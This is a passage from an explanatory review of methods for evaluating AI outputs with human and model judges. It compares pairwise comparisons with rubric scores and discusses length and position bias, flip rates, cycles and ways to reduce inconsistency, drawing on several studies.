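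Most evaluators can't afford 17 experts per task, so the win rate is the better guide for them. Pairwise comparisons were right 12.7 percentage points more often than scoring (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 18.6), or about one more correct judgement in every eight.

Pairwise comparisons were also much quicker. Based on the median times, a lawyer would need about two minutes to compare two outputs and more than nine to score both.

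The rubrics seem to have done badly because most criteria covered things that all three versions contained. If a criterion is whether a memo mentions the filing deadline, for instance, a muddled memo can earn the same point as a clear one. When the researchers compared the points that outputs from different levels received on the same criterion, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. Where an excellent and an intermediate output got different points, the excellent one got more in only 57% of cases. Many of these comparisons were between scores from different lawyers, which adds noise. Crowding at the top does not explain the poor results, because the lawyers' total scores covered the whole range.

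A better rubric might therefore have narrowed the gap, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Their six qualities also always rose and fell together, which doesn't happen in real work. They tested whether this mattered by mixing the levels of the qualities within an output, with GPT-5.4. Comparisons still had the higher win rate, by 13 points. The gap had been about 16 points for neighbouring levels of the original outputs, and a change that small could be chance.

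The seven lawyers with 20 or more years' experience agreed least with the intended order, which casts some doubt on a benchmark that treats that order as the truth. Their comparisons favoured the higher level only 55.7% of the time, and their rubric scores only 50.6%.

### Model judges on the same legal work

The researchers gave the same work to eight model judges, and comparisons had the higher win rate for all eight. The table shows five of these judges.

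| Judge | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

Four of the five models did worse than chance with rubrics. GPT-5.4 did so because of the points it deducted. The rubrics award points for what an output should contain and subtract points for invented facts, irrelevant material and other faults. GPT-5.4 awarded an average of 9.4 points to intermediate outputs, 9.9 to good ones and 10.3 to excellent ones, as intended. But it also deducted 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0 points respectively, which left the excellent outputs with the lowest total.

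When the researchers ignored the deductions, GPT-5.4's average scores put 64 of the 90 pairs of levels in the right order, up from 33. Its pooled comparisons also got 64 right. So this judge's trouble with rubrics came from how it applied the deductions, and scoring itself was no less sensitive than comparing. Ignoring the deductions made little difference for the lawyers.

GPT-5.4's deductions may still be correct, since the excellent outputs were longer and had more room for mistakes. A company whose rubric has penalties should look at the awarded and deducted points separately before it trusts the total.

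The high win rates of the Claude judges call for caution too. A Claude model wrote all the outputs, so other Claude models may share its idea of what "excellent" means. Length is a bigger worry, because the higher-level output was also the longer one in 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons. A judge that always picked the longer output would have beaten every lawyer and every model in the table.

### How much of the advantage is length

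Yang and colleagues tested the role of length by reversing the length gap between the excellent and good outputs. For example, if the excellent output had 1,400 words and the good one 1,000, they kept the excellent output and had Claude write a new good one of about 1,800 words. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged 300 such pairs, each of which they had already judged in its original form. The excellent output won 70.3% of these comparisons before the reversal and 43.7% after it.

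A simple model splits the original advantage into two parts. L is the part that goes with being longer, and Q is everything else:

before: 50% + Q + L = 70.3%

after: 50% + Q − L = 43.7%

Half the difference between the two win rates gives L = 13.3 points, which leaves Q = 7.0 points. About 66% of the advantage above chance is therefore associated with length. This estimate is imprecise because there were only twelve lawyers, and its 95% confidence interval is about 44% to 94%.

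The researchers warn against calling all of this bias. In legal work, a longer answer may cover more exceptions and consequences, and a lawyer who prefers it for that reason is judging quality. The new outputs may also have differed in more than length, because a model that has to write 800 more words may add useful analysis. The calculation also assumes that being longer helps the excellent output exactly as much as being shorter hurts it.

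These warnings are reasonable, but the result still weakens the case for comparisons. After the reversal, the lawyers on balance preferred the output that was supposed to be worse. Either length influenced them more than the intended differences did, or the longer outputs really were better and the intended order no longer held. With length balanced out, the model's estimated win rate for the excellent outputs is 57%, not far above the 54.2% for rubric scores. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the rubric scores come from pairs in which the better output was also longer. The researchers repeated only the comparisons, so the reversal's effect on scores is unknown.

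The support company can run a simple version of this check by counting how often the staff and the model each picked the longer reply in the 100 pairs both have judged. If the staff picked it in 55 pairs and the model in 75, the model favors longer replies more than the staff do.

Nagl (2026), in *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*, accepts that comparisons recovered the order better in this experiment, but still recommends rubrics as the default for legal exams. A rubric states the standard in advance and lets a student dispute each criterion, whereas a comparison gives no reasons to dispute. This recommendation seems right for exams, where someone has to justify each grade. A company that only wants to know which of two systems is better needs reasons less, although it may still want a short rubric for things it must not get wrong, such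 as the refund policy.

### What else comparisons pick up

Features other than length can also sway a comparison. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) tested several models as judges of speech. One of them, SQ-LLM, gave recordings and louder versions of them the same score on average, but preferred the louder version in 59.1% of comparisons. Speech with richer content had no consistent advantage in the judges' scores, but won between 57% and 84.6% of comparisons. The comparisons revealed a preference for both features, though richer content may well be a merit and loudness probably is not.

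A judge comparing two outputs has to choose based on their differences. If the outputs are equally good, only superficial differences are left. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini picked winners between responses that they scored nearly the same.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing a response's style could reverse a model judge's preference. They took pairs of chat responses from MT-Bench and recorded which one the judge preferred. Then o3-mini rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, under instructions to leave the facts unchanged, including any mistakes. They counted a flip if the judge then preferred the rewritten response. The judges were Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen2.5 72B.

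Pairwise comparisons flipped in about 35% of cases, while preferences derived from scores on a 7-point scale flipped in about 9%. The larger models did not flip less often than the small ones. Averaged over the three kinds of rewrite, Llama 3.3 70B flipped in 37.8% of comparisons and Llama 3.2 3B in 32.8%.

A low flip rate isn't necessarily good, however, because a judge that gave every response a 5 would never flip. Tone is also arguably relevant in a chat response, since a customer may reasonably prefer a reply that sounds confident. And even a neutral rewrite would probably flip some close pairs. The 35% is therefore a better measure of how easily pairwise verdicts change than of how often they are wrong.

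A second experiment deals with most of these objections. Tripathi and colleagues wrote prompts with exact formatting rules, such as a number of paragraphs or a list of required keywords, so that a program could check which responses obeyed them. They told the judges to consider only those rules. When two responses obeyed every rule and differed only in style, the judges gave them equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases. In pairwise comparisons, the same judges called a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although the prompt allowed ties.

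Next, the researchers compared a response that obeyed all the rules with one that broke some of them. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B usually recognised the better response in either format. When the worse response was made more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if it broke only one or two of the three rules. Scoring accuracy hardly changed. The scores therefore reflected the broken rules rather than the tone, so coarseness alone doesn't explain their stability.

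When the researchers made the responses of the three lowest-ranked systems on MT-Bench more assertive, those systems rose well up the ranking based on Llama 3.3 70B's comparisons and moved less in the ranking based on its scores. If the support company's system B is no more accurate than A but sounds more confident, B is more likely to win with pairwise comparison than with scoring.

### Ordinary pairs and misleading pairs

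Whether comparisons work better than scores seems to depend on the kind of pairs the judge sees. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses two datasets. One has 1,131 human judgements of ordinary MT-Bench responses, and the other, LLMBar-Adversarial, has 319 pairs in which one output looks good but doesn't follow the instruction. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each judge agreed with the human label. The last column is for a remedy discussed later.

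| Judge | Ordinary: scores | Ordinary: comparisons | Misleading: scores | Misleading: comparisons | Misleading: comparisons after separate reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52 | 61 | 52 | 36 | 54 |
| GPT-4 | 55 | 68 | 83 | 78 | 81 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62 | 67 | 78 | 68 | 78 |
| GPT-4o | 52 | 69 | 88 | 86 | 86 |

For every judge in the table, comparisons do better than scores on ordinary pairs and worse on misleading pairs. Some of this reversal may come from how the scores were produced. On the ordinary pairs, the judges gave plain grades, which often tie. On the misleading pairs, Jeong and colleagues used averages over the judge's probabilities for each grade, which almost never tie.

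They checked this using such averages on 358 mostly ordinary pairs from another benchmark, RewardBench. Comparisons still did better, but for GPT-4o the lead was under 4 points (93.9% against 90.2%), compared with 17 points on MT-Bench. Because the pairs are different, the two leads don't isolate the effect of ties, but ties probably account for much of the 17 points.

The disadvantage of comparisons on misleading pairs also shrinks as the judges get better, from 16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2 for GPT-4o. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so current judges may have no such disadvantage on pairs of this difficulty. Features that are harder to recognize as misleading can still sway them, as citations did with GPT-5.5 in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues.

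Jeong and colleagues asked the judges to explain the strengths and weaknesses of both outputs before choosing, and read 100 explanations that ended in the wrong choice. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the worse output but gave the fault too little weight and picked that output anyway.

### When there is little to detect

People have the same difficulty with outputs that barely differ. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) had crowdworkers judge five summaries of each of 100 news articles, four by different systems and one from the original dataset. In some studies the workers scored each summary from 1 to 7, and in others they ranked all five without ties. They judged how coherent the summaries were in one pair of studies, and how repetitive they were in another.

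| Quality judged | Format | Agreement between workers (Krippendorff's alpha) | Correlation between system scores from two halves of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Scores | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| Coherence | Ranking | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Repetition | Scores | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Repetition | Ranking | 0.18 | 0.91 |

Ranking was more reliable for coherence, and scoring for repetition. Most summaries contained little repetition, so most repetition scores were 7. Some workers complained that it was hard to rank summaries with no noticeable repetition, and Steen and Markert suspect that many of these rankings were arbitrary.

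Scores that cluster near the top of the scale are sometimes correct. If nearly all of the company's replies follow the refund policy, nearly all of them should get full marks for it, and forcing a ranking will only add noise. Helpfulness and clarity vary more, so they suit pairwise comparison better.

The difference matters less with enough workers, since even the worst combination then gave almost the same ranking of the systems when repeated (last column of the table). Part of ranking's lead in alpha for coherence may also come from differences in workers' leniency, which lower agreement on scores but cancel out when systems are compared.

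*Peering Through Preferences*, an earlier study of people and model judges, found that preferences inferred from the two formats disagreed 60% of the time. Its explanation for people is that they gave higher scores to denser responses but favoured accuracy when they compared the same responses. This is contrary to the results for Llama and Qwen, so comparing does not always draw attention to style, or scoring to substance. A company should check how each format affects its own staff and model judge.

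### Getting finer scores

One way to reduce ties is to average the grades a model judge could give, weighted by their probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, including each possible grade, but normally outputs only one word. The evaluator therefore needs access to the probabilities.

Suppose a model judge gives reply A a 10% probability of a 3, 60% of a 4 and 30% of a 5, and gives reply B 35%, 55% and 10% for the same grades. If each reply is scored by its most probable grade, both get a 4 and tie. If each is scored by its probability-weighted average, A gets 4.20 (0.1 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 5) and B gets 3.75, so A scores higher.

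*Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (Lawrence, Williamson and Shelton, 2025) reports how well two small judges' scores correlated with human scores for summaries, dialogue and stories, using both methods with the same prompt. Averaging over the probabilities gave a higher correlation in five of the six combinations of judge and text type. It raised Llama 3 8B's correlation from 0.25 to 0.38 for stories, but lowered it from 0.34 to 0.32 for summaries, the one exception.

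The method has two practical limits. Some providers don't reveal the probabilities. And if a model reasons at length before it grades, the reasoning may already determine the grade, so nearly all the probability falls on one number. The alternative in both cases is to ask several times and average the answers, which costs more. Lawrence and colleagues measured how many samples this takes in a method of their own, which reached a correlation of 0.37 when it used the probabilities. When it used sampled answers instead, it reached 0.09 with one sample, 0.21 with ten, 0.31 with 100 and 0.36 with 1,000. Their judge chose between a few words rather than grades, so the numbers won't be exactly the same for grading, but three or four repeats are clearly a weak substitute for the probabilities.

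Their own method calculates a score from comparisons. A model writes the worst and the best possible summary of an article, then three of intermediate quality. These five reference summaries are worth 1 to 5 points, from worst to best. The judge compares the new summary with each reference and answers "better", "similar" or "worse". The score adds a reference's points if the new summary is better and subtracts them if it is worse, weighted by the judge's probabilities. A summary that is certainly better than references 1 and 2, similar to 3 and worse than 4 and 5 scores 1 + 2 − 4 − 5 = −6.

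Comparing each output with five reference outputs gives it a score of its own, so an evaluator can set a minimum standard, which ordinary pairwise comparisons don't allow. With Llama 3 8B, these scores correlated with human scores slightly better than plain scoring did for summaries (0.37 against 0.34) and clearly better for stories (0.43 against 0.25). However, each new prompt needs its own references, so a company with 1,000 different support questions would need 5,000 reference replies. The method therefore suits an evaluator who judges many systems on the same few prompts.

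### Reasoning about each output separately

The other remedy, which Jeong and colleagues call PREPAIR, makes comparisons less superficial. The judge first sees the instruction with output A alone and writes a short assessment. It does the same for output B, without seeing A or the first assessment. It then sees both outputs and both assessments, and chooses. In one of their examples, the instruction is to give an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. One output lists nine applications, and the other describes a robot vacuum cleaner. GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the list when it discussed the two together, because the list covered more. When it assessed the list alone, it wrote that the instruction was to give a single example, and it then chose the vacuum cleaner.

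On the misleading pairs, this raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 36% to 54% and that of GPT-4o mini from 68% to 78%. The improvement came from assessing each output separately. When the judges wrote the same two assessments with both outputs in view, GPT-3.5 Turbo reached only 38% and GPT-4o mini 69%. On ordinary pairs, the method lowered accuracy by about 3 points for GPT-4o mini and about 2.5 for GPT-4.

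The remedy barely helped GPT-4o, the strongest of these judges. Its accuracy rose by 0.3 points on the misleading pairs and 0.1 on the ordinary ones, a net gain of one pair in each case. Separate assessments take two extra calls when there are only two outputs. With 16 outputs per prompt, they take far fewer extra calls per comparison, since 16 assessments serve all 120 pairs. With only two systems and a current model judge, the support company should first try the method on the pairs its staff have labelled, and adopt it only if the judge agrees with those labels more often.

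## How consistent each format is

An evaluator can test a judge's *consistency*, or how far it agrees with itself, without any labelled pairs. Four useful checks are repeating the same judgement, swapping the order of the two outputs, looking for cycles among three or more outputs, and seeing whether the winner of each comparison also has the higher score. A judge that contradicts itself must be wrong some of the time, but passing all four checks doesn't show that a judge is accurate, since one that always favours the longer reply would pass them.

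### Repeating the same judgement

For the first check, the evaluator sends the judge the same prompt several times. The *flip rate* is the share of runs that differ from the most common verdict. If a model judge picks reply A in seven of ten runs, B in two and a tie in one, its flip rate is 30%. At those rates, two new runs would give different verdicts 46% of the time (1 − 0.7² − 0.2² − 0.1²). The staff would need at least a week between repeats, as the students in the grading-scale study had.

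*The Coin Flip Judge?* ran this check on GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, using 29 questions from ten categories. Each question had two good responses, one from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. Each judge compared the two responses 50 times and scored each one 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. The temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, was at the default of 1.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
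|---|---|---|
| Mean flip rate | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median flip rate | 4% | 6% |
| Highest flip rate | 46% | 56% |
| Questions with no flips | 8 of 29 | 10 of 29 |
| Mean gap between the two responses' average scores | 0.19 | 0.36 |

The flips came mostly from a few questions, often about coding, writing or reasoning. The last row is the basis for the earlier finding that these judges pick winners between responses they score nearly the same, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Scores for the same response varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so averages of 50 scores would differ by about 0.1 through chance alone. The actual gaps are larger, which suggests that the scores reflect some differences between the responses. Both sets of responses also averaged more than 9 out of 10, which left little room for larger gaps.

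With noise of that size, a response that is truly 0.36 points better would get the higher score in a single pair of scores only about two thirds of the time. A single comparison matched the judge's own majority verdict about 86% of the time. This rough calculation suggests that one comparison is more repeatable than one pair of scores at this temperature.

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs improves consistency, but slowly. The majority of three runs matched the 50-run verdict 90% of the time, and eleven runs raised this to 95%. The 15 least stable questions needed 15 runs to reach 90%. Lowering the temperature to 0 cut the mean flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Neither method addresses sensitivity to the prompt's wording, and a second prompt with the same meaning changed the majority winner in 5 of 20 cases.

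Larger judges also vary at temperature 0. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each on responses from ten systems. On Arena-Hard, where the judge compares each system's answers to 500 prompts with those of a fixed baseline, the flip rate was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 5% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ayyagari suspects the cause is that cloud providers process many requests together, which can change how numbers round, but did not test this. Gemini was about as repeatable when it gave scores. On MT-Bench, which of two systems scored higher on a prompt changed between runs in 5.4% of cases.

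These flips mostly averaged out in Gemini's ranking, and its top systems were the same in all ten runs. With the two Sonnet judges, the top three or top five differed in about half of the pairs of runs. Even with Gemini, four to six of the nine neighbouring pairs in the ranking were too close to separate statistically. That uncertainty came from the limited number of prompts, so rerunning the judge would not remove it.

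### Swapping the order

In the second check, the judge compares each pair of outputs twice, once in each order. The evaluator records which output won, not which position, and counts the pairs whose verdict changes.

Suppose a model judge gives the same verdict on 60 of 100 pairs when the order of the replies is swapped, preferring system B on 36 of them. On the other 40, it picks whichever reply comes first. If the company always shows A first, A wins 64 to 36. If it shows both orders and splits the 40 evenly, B wins 56 to 44. Using both orders removes A's advantage, but the 40 unstable pairs still shrink B's lead, which was 60% to 40% on the stable ones.

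*Position bias* is a judge's tendency to favour the output in one position. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured it on MT-Bench as the distance between the first position's win rate and 50%. It was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B were also highly repeatable, with a test–retest reliability above 0.95, so repeating a judgement in the same order can't reveal position bias.

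A stable pair gives each position one win, so only flipped pairs can create this bias. In the example above, 40 flips in 100 pairs produce a bias of 20 points. Leaving ties aside, Qwen's bias of 19.2 points means that at least 38% of its verdicts changed with the order. A judge with many flips can still have a bias near zero, because flips towards the first position cancel flips towards the second.

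The favoured position also depends on the judge and the task. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 order-dependent results. It picked whichever summary came second in both orders in 794 of them, and whichever came first in one. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, found that the direction can reverse between tasks for a single judge. When order changed GPT-5.4-mini's verdict, the model favoured the first text 97% of the time in a readability task but 3% of the time with student essays. An evaluator therefore can't measure position bias on one task and subtract it on another.

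In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, may have preferred its own responses rather than whichever response came first. It chose response A on 21 of 29 questions, which the paper treats as a preference for the first position. But GPT-4o-mini had written every response A, and the order of the responses was random.

An evaluator with both orders can also add position to the Bradley–Terry model, an old extension that *DIAL* (2026) describes for model judges. If output i comes first, its chance of winning becomes:

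P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j + b)))

Here b is the advantage an output gets from being shown first. With b = 0.405, the first of two equally good outputs wins 60% of the time instead of 50%. An output that would win 95% of the time without the advantage wins 96.6% with it, so order matters most when the two outputs are close in quality.

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the swap check on thirteen model judges. Their test set, Sage, has 650 questions with six answers each, or 15 pairs per question. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy version, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six in the hard version. The table shows how often swapping the order of the answers changed a verdict, including changes between a win and a tie.

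| Judge | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.5% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% |

The judges ran at their default temperatures, so these figures mix position bias with variation between runs. To separate the two, an evaluator can also run each pair twice in the same order. If 10% of verdicts change when the order stays the same and 25% change when it is swapped, position accounts for roughly 15 percentage points.

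For the last row, 20 graduate students judged pairs from 50 questions, and a different student judged each order. Feng and colleagues conclude from this row that human judgement is an unreliable gold standard, but the human figures include disagreement between people, while the model figures compare each model with itself. Even so, people were more consistent than ten of the thirteen models on the hard set.

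When a judge's verdict flips with the order of the outputs, it is a poor guide to the right answer. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) found that four judges' first verdicts matched the reference label on 47% to 51% of flipped pairs. The result has to be near 50% because exactly one of the two verdicts can be right. The result for stable pairs is more useful, and there the verdicts matched the label only 60% to 69% of the time.

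Scoring one output at a time avoids this kind of position bias, but the order in which the prompt lists the grades could still affect the score. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests for this by rearranging the grades. For a 5-point scale, it uses ten arrangements in which every grade appears equally often in every position. An evaluator can test the order of a rubric's criteria in the same way.

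### Cycles

The third check needs at least three outputs for the same prompt. The judge compares every pair, and the evaluator looks for cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The support company has only two systems, so it can't get a cycle unless it adds a third.

A Bradley–Terry model cannot represent a cycle, because it gives each system a single strength score, s. Suppose A beats B in 70% of repeated comparisons, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%. The scores would have to satisfy s_A > s_B, s_B > s_C and s_C > s_A, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three systems the same score and so predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, rather than 70%.

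A cycle made of single verdicts is much weaker evidence. For example, three systems fit the model perfectly if A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 60% and A beats C 77.8%. With one verdict per pair, the chance that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.222, or 9.3%. The opposite cycle is equally likely, so nearly 19% of such triples would form a cycle by chance. Only repeated comparisons can show whether a cycle is real.

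Even when few triples form a cycle, many prompts can have at least one. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When GPT-4o-mini judged coherence, 1.4% of triples formed a cycle, but 47% of documents had at least one. Eight summaries form 56 triples, so a rate of 1.4% already means 0.8 cycles per document on average. Gupta and Kumar nonetheless consider the 47% a warning that one would miss from the 1.4% alone. Reversing as few verdicts as possible to remove the cycles did not consistently bring the rankings closer to human ones.

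Some cycles have a cause other than noise. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026), seven open-weight models repeatedly chose from pairs of jokes, moral dilemmas, cities and isotopes. Under a Bradley–Terry model, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must beat C at least as often as either of those happens. The models broke this rule more than random noise around a single ordering could explain, even when the prompt and the order of the options stayed the same.

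Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model mixes several orderings, each consistent by itself. Suppose, for example, that three support replies rank A, B, C on accuracy, B, C, A on tone, and C, A, B on brevity. A judge that applies one criterion at random each time will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each in two thirds of comparisons. It is uncertain how often this happens with model judges, because the experiment did not involve judging generated texts and one ordering was enough for Gemma 3 12B on three of the four tasks.

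Fixing the criteria in advance should help if this explanation is right. Feng and colleagues had judges write a rubric once for each question and apply it to every pair. This reduced the number of order-dependent verdicts by 16.1%, which is useful, but most of them remained.

They also measured how many of a judge's verdicts would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. Each question has 30 verdicts, two for each of its 15 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro needed an average of 4.08 changes per question on the hard set. Most of these came from pairs whose verdict depends on the order in which the outputs are shown. Each such pair requires at least one change, and together they account for 3.75, which leaves 0.33 for contradictions between different pairs. The remainder is 0.16 for GPT-5 Chat and about 1.5 for people. The models mostly contradicted themselves about single pairs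 and had few additional cycles.

### Scores against comparisons

For the fourth check, the judge scores every output on its own and also compares the outputs in pairs, and the evaluator checks whether the winner of each pair has the higher score. If reply A gets a 4 and reply B a 3, but the judge prefers B, the two results contradict each other. If both replies get a 4 and the judge prefers B, the scale may just be too coarse.

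The earlier finding that the formats disagree about 60% of the time does not separate these two cases. In *Peering Through Preferences*, GPT-3.5 Turbo judged 42,000 pairs in both formats, and people judged 500. A breakdown of its results shows that most disagreements involved a tie.

| Result | GPT-3.5 Turbo | People |
|---|---|---|
| The formats agree | 42.0% | 40.6% |
| Scores tie, comparison has a winner | 29.7% | 27.5% |
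| Comparison ties, scores differ | 19.4% | 17.5% |
| The formats pick opposite winners | 8.9% | 14.2% |

The headline figure therefore overstates how often the two formats contradict each other, but the last row is still worrying. Both formats produced a winner in only 23% of the pairs judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo and about 42% of those judged by people. In those pairs, the winners differed 38% of the time for the model and 34% for people, compared with 50% if the winners were chosen at random.

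The format also affected which system came out ahead. The researchers trained one reward model, a program that predicts quality, on GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores and another on its comparisons. Each then picked the best of 64 responses from the same language model. When people compared the chosen responses with those of a reference model, the score-trained model's picks raised the win rate from 33.9% to 39.2%, and the comparison-trained model's picks raised it to 45.1%. When people scored the responses instead, the two were nearly tied, with gains of 5 points for the score-trained model and about 4 for the comparison-trained model.

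Newer judges still have this problem. Feng and colleagues scored each Sage answer twice, averaged the two scores, and counted how often the answer with the higher average also won the pairwise comparison.

| Judge | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 77.7% | 41.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.2% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.5% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5% | 40.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 53.1% | 20.2% |

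Random scores without ties would match a comparison half the time, so the results below 50% on the hard set probably reflect many ties. Judges also rank differently on this check than on the swap check. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most stable of the thirteen when the order changed, but its scores and comparisons agreed less often than those of GPT-5 Chat, which was much less stable. An evaluator who plans to use only comparisons should give the swap check more weight.

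### Using probabilities to remove contradictions

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to reduce two kinds of inconsistency. The first is a conflict between scores and pairwise comparisons, including cases where one gives a tie and the other doesn't. The second is a conflict among the comparisons themselves, which can be a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A) or a case where A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C don't tie.

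The evaluator calculates scores with the probability-weighted average described earlier, but on a 100-point scale instead of a 5-point one. It first adjusts the grades' probabilities to add up to 1, then takes the average and converts it back to the original scale.

The judge compares the two outputs in both orders, and the evaluator adds up the probabilities for each result. Suppose that with A first, the judge gives A a 50% chance of being better, B 30% and a tie 20%. With B first, it gives A 25%, B 60% and a tie 15%. The usual method records a tie, because the most likely winner changed with the order. The new method picks B, because the probabilities add up to 75 for A, 90 for B and 35 for a tie.

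The table shows inconsistency before and after. The right-hand columns give the share of five-response groups whose comparisons contain at least one contradiction.

| Judge | Scores against comparisons: before | After | Among comparisons: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% | 29.2% | 54.7% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 23.8% | 37.0% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 14.9% | 15.2% | 4.4% |
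| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 22.6% | 24.3% | 6.0% |

Most of the improvement in the scores came from an existing, simpler way of summing over the probabilities. That technique reduced Llama 3.1 70B's rate to 15.8%, and the new method lowered it by less than one percentage point further.

Part of the improvement in the comparisons comes automatically from having fewer ties. The usual method produces many ties, and Wang and colleagues found that ties caused most of the contradictions. Some of those contradictions weren't errors. A judge may detect the difference between no typos and two, but miss a difference of only one. It would then reasonably tie the reply with one typo with each of the others, and still prefer the reply with none to the reply with two.

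The method also matched the reference verdicts more often, by 1.2 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 6.9 for Llama 3.2 3B. But part of this gain, as with GenArena, comes from counting ties as wrong. The method is still worth trying where the provider reveals the probabilities, since both orders have to be run anyway and the extra arithmetic takes negligible compute.

### Repeating a human study

An evaluator can also ask whether a whole study would give the same ranking if other people repeated it. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) measures this for human judges by comparing pairs of studies with the same design. The first study in a pair is stable if every two systems that differ significantly in it are in the same order in the second study, even if the second study's differences aren't significant. *Stable ranking probability*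 is the share of all ordered pairs of studies in which the first study is stable.

For example, one study ranks three systems A, B, C and finds A significantly better than both others. A second study ranks them A, C, B and finds every difference significant. The first study is stable against the second because A still comes first. The second is not stable against the first because the first ranks B ahead of C. The stable ranking probability for these two studies is therefore 50%.

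This stability measure is stricter than a rank correlation. With 15 systems there are 105 pairs, and swapping two neighbours lowers Kendall's tau only from 1 to 0.98, but the stability measure counts the study as unstable if the difference between those two was significant. However, a study too small to detect any significant differences always counts as stable, so an evaluator should also report the number of significant differences.

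Riley and colleagues simulated many small studies from a large set of translation ratings, in which three professionals had marked the errors in every translation. For English to German, rankings were roughly twice as stable when the same person judged all systems' translations of a document as when translations were assigned freely. For a fixed number of ratings, rating more documents once each gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice each. Standardising each person's scores helped most when the work was badly divided. The support company should therefore have the same staff member judge both replies to a question, even if it collects scores instead of comparisons.

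### When inconsistency matters

Brocai and Becker argue that researchers worry too much about inconsistency, because it is concentrated in pairs of nearly equal quality. If two texts have a Bradley–Terry gap of 0.2, the better one should win only 55% of the time, so frequent flips are normal. With a gap of 3, it should win 95% of the time, and a flip suggests that something is wrong. Under the model, reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by the size of the gap, so a reversal at a gap of 3 changes it 15 times as much as one at a gap of 0.2.

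The test used six small LLM judges on 200 school texts that teachers had compared for readability, and on 200 student essays. The table shows four of the judges on the readability task. Consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict after the two texts switched order, and the last column shows the correlation with the human ranking.

| Judge | Consistency: all pairs | Closest quarter | Farthest quarter | Correlation with human ranking |
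|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.83 |

Gemma 3 4B changed its verdict on most pairs, yet it ranked the texts about as well as GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma 3 12B ranked them better than GPT-5.4-nano, although they were less consistent on close pairs. None of the six judges produced a pure cycle on either task, and nearly all their contradictions involved ties.

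Over both tasks, consistency on the farthest pairs correlated at 0.90 with the quality of the ranking, and consistency on the closest pairs at only 0.25. The 0.90 correlation is strong, even with just twelve combinations of judge and task. The claim that overall consistency is a poor guide is less secure. Overall consistency correlated at 0.56 with ranking quality, which is not small, and twelve points are too few to establish a correlation of that size. A low overall figure is still a reason to check which pairs the judge was inconsistent on before deciding whether to reject it.

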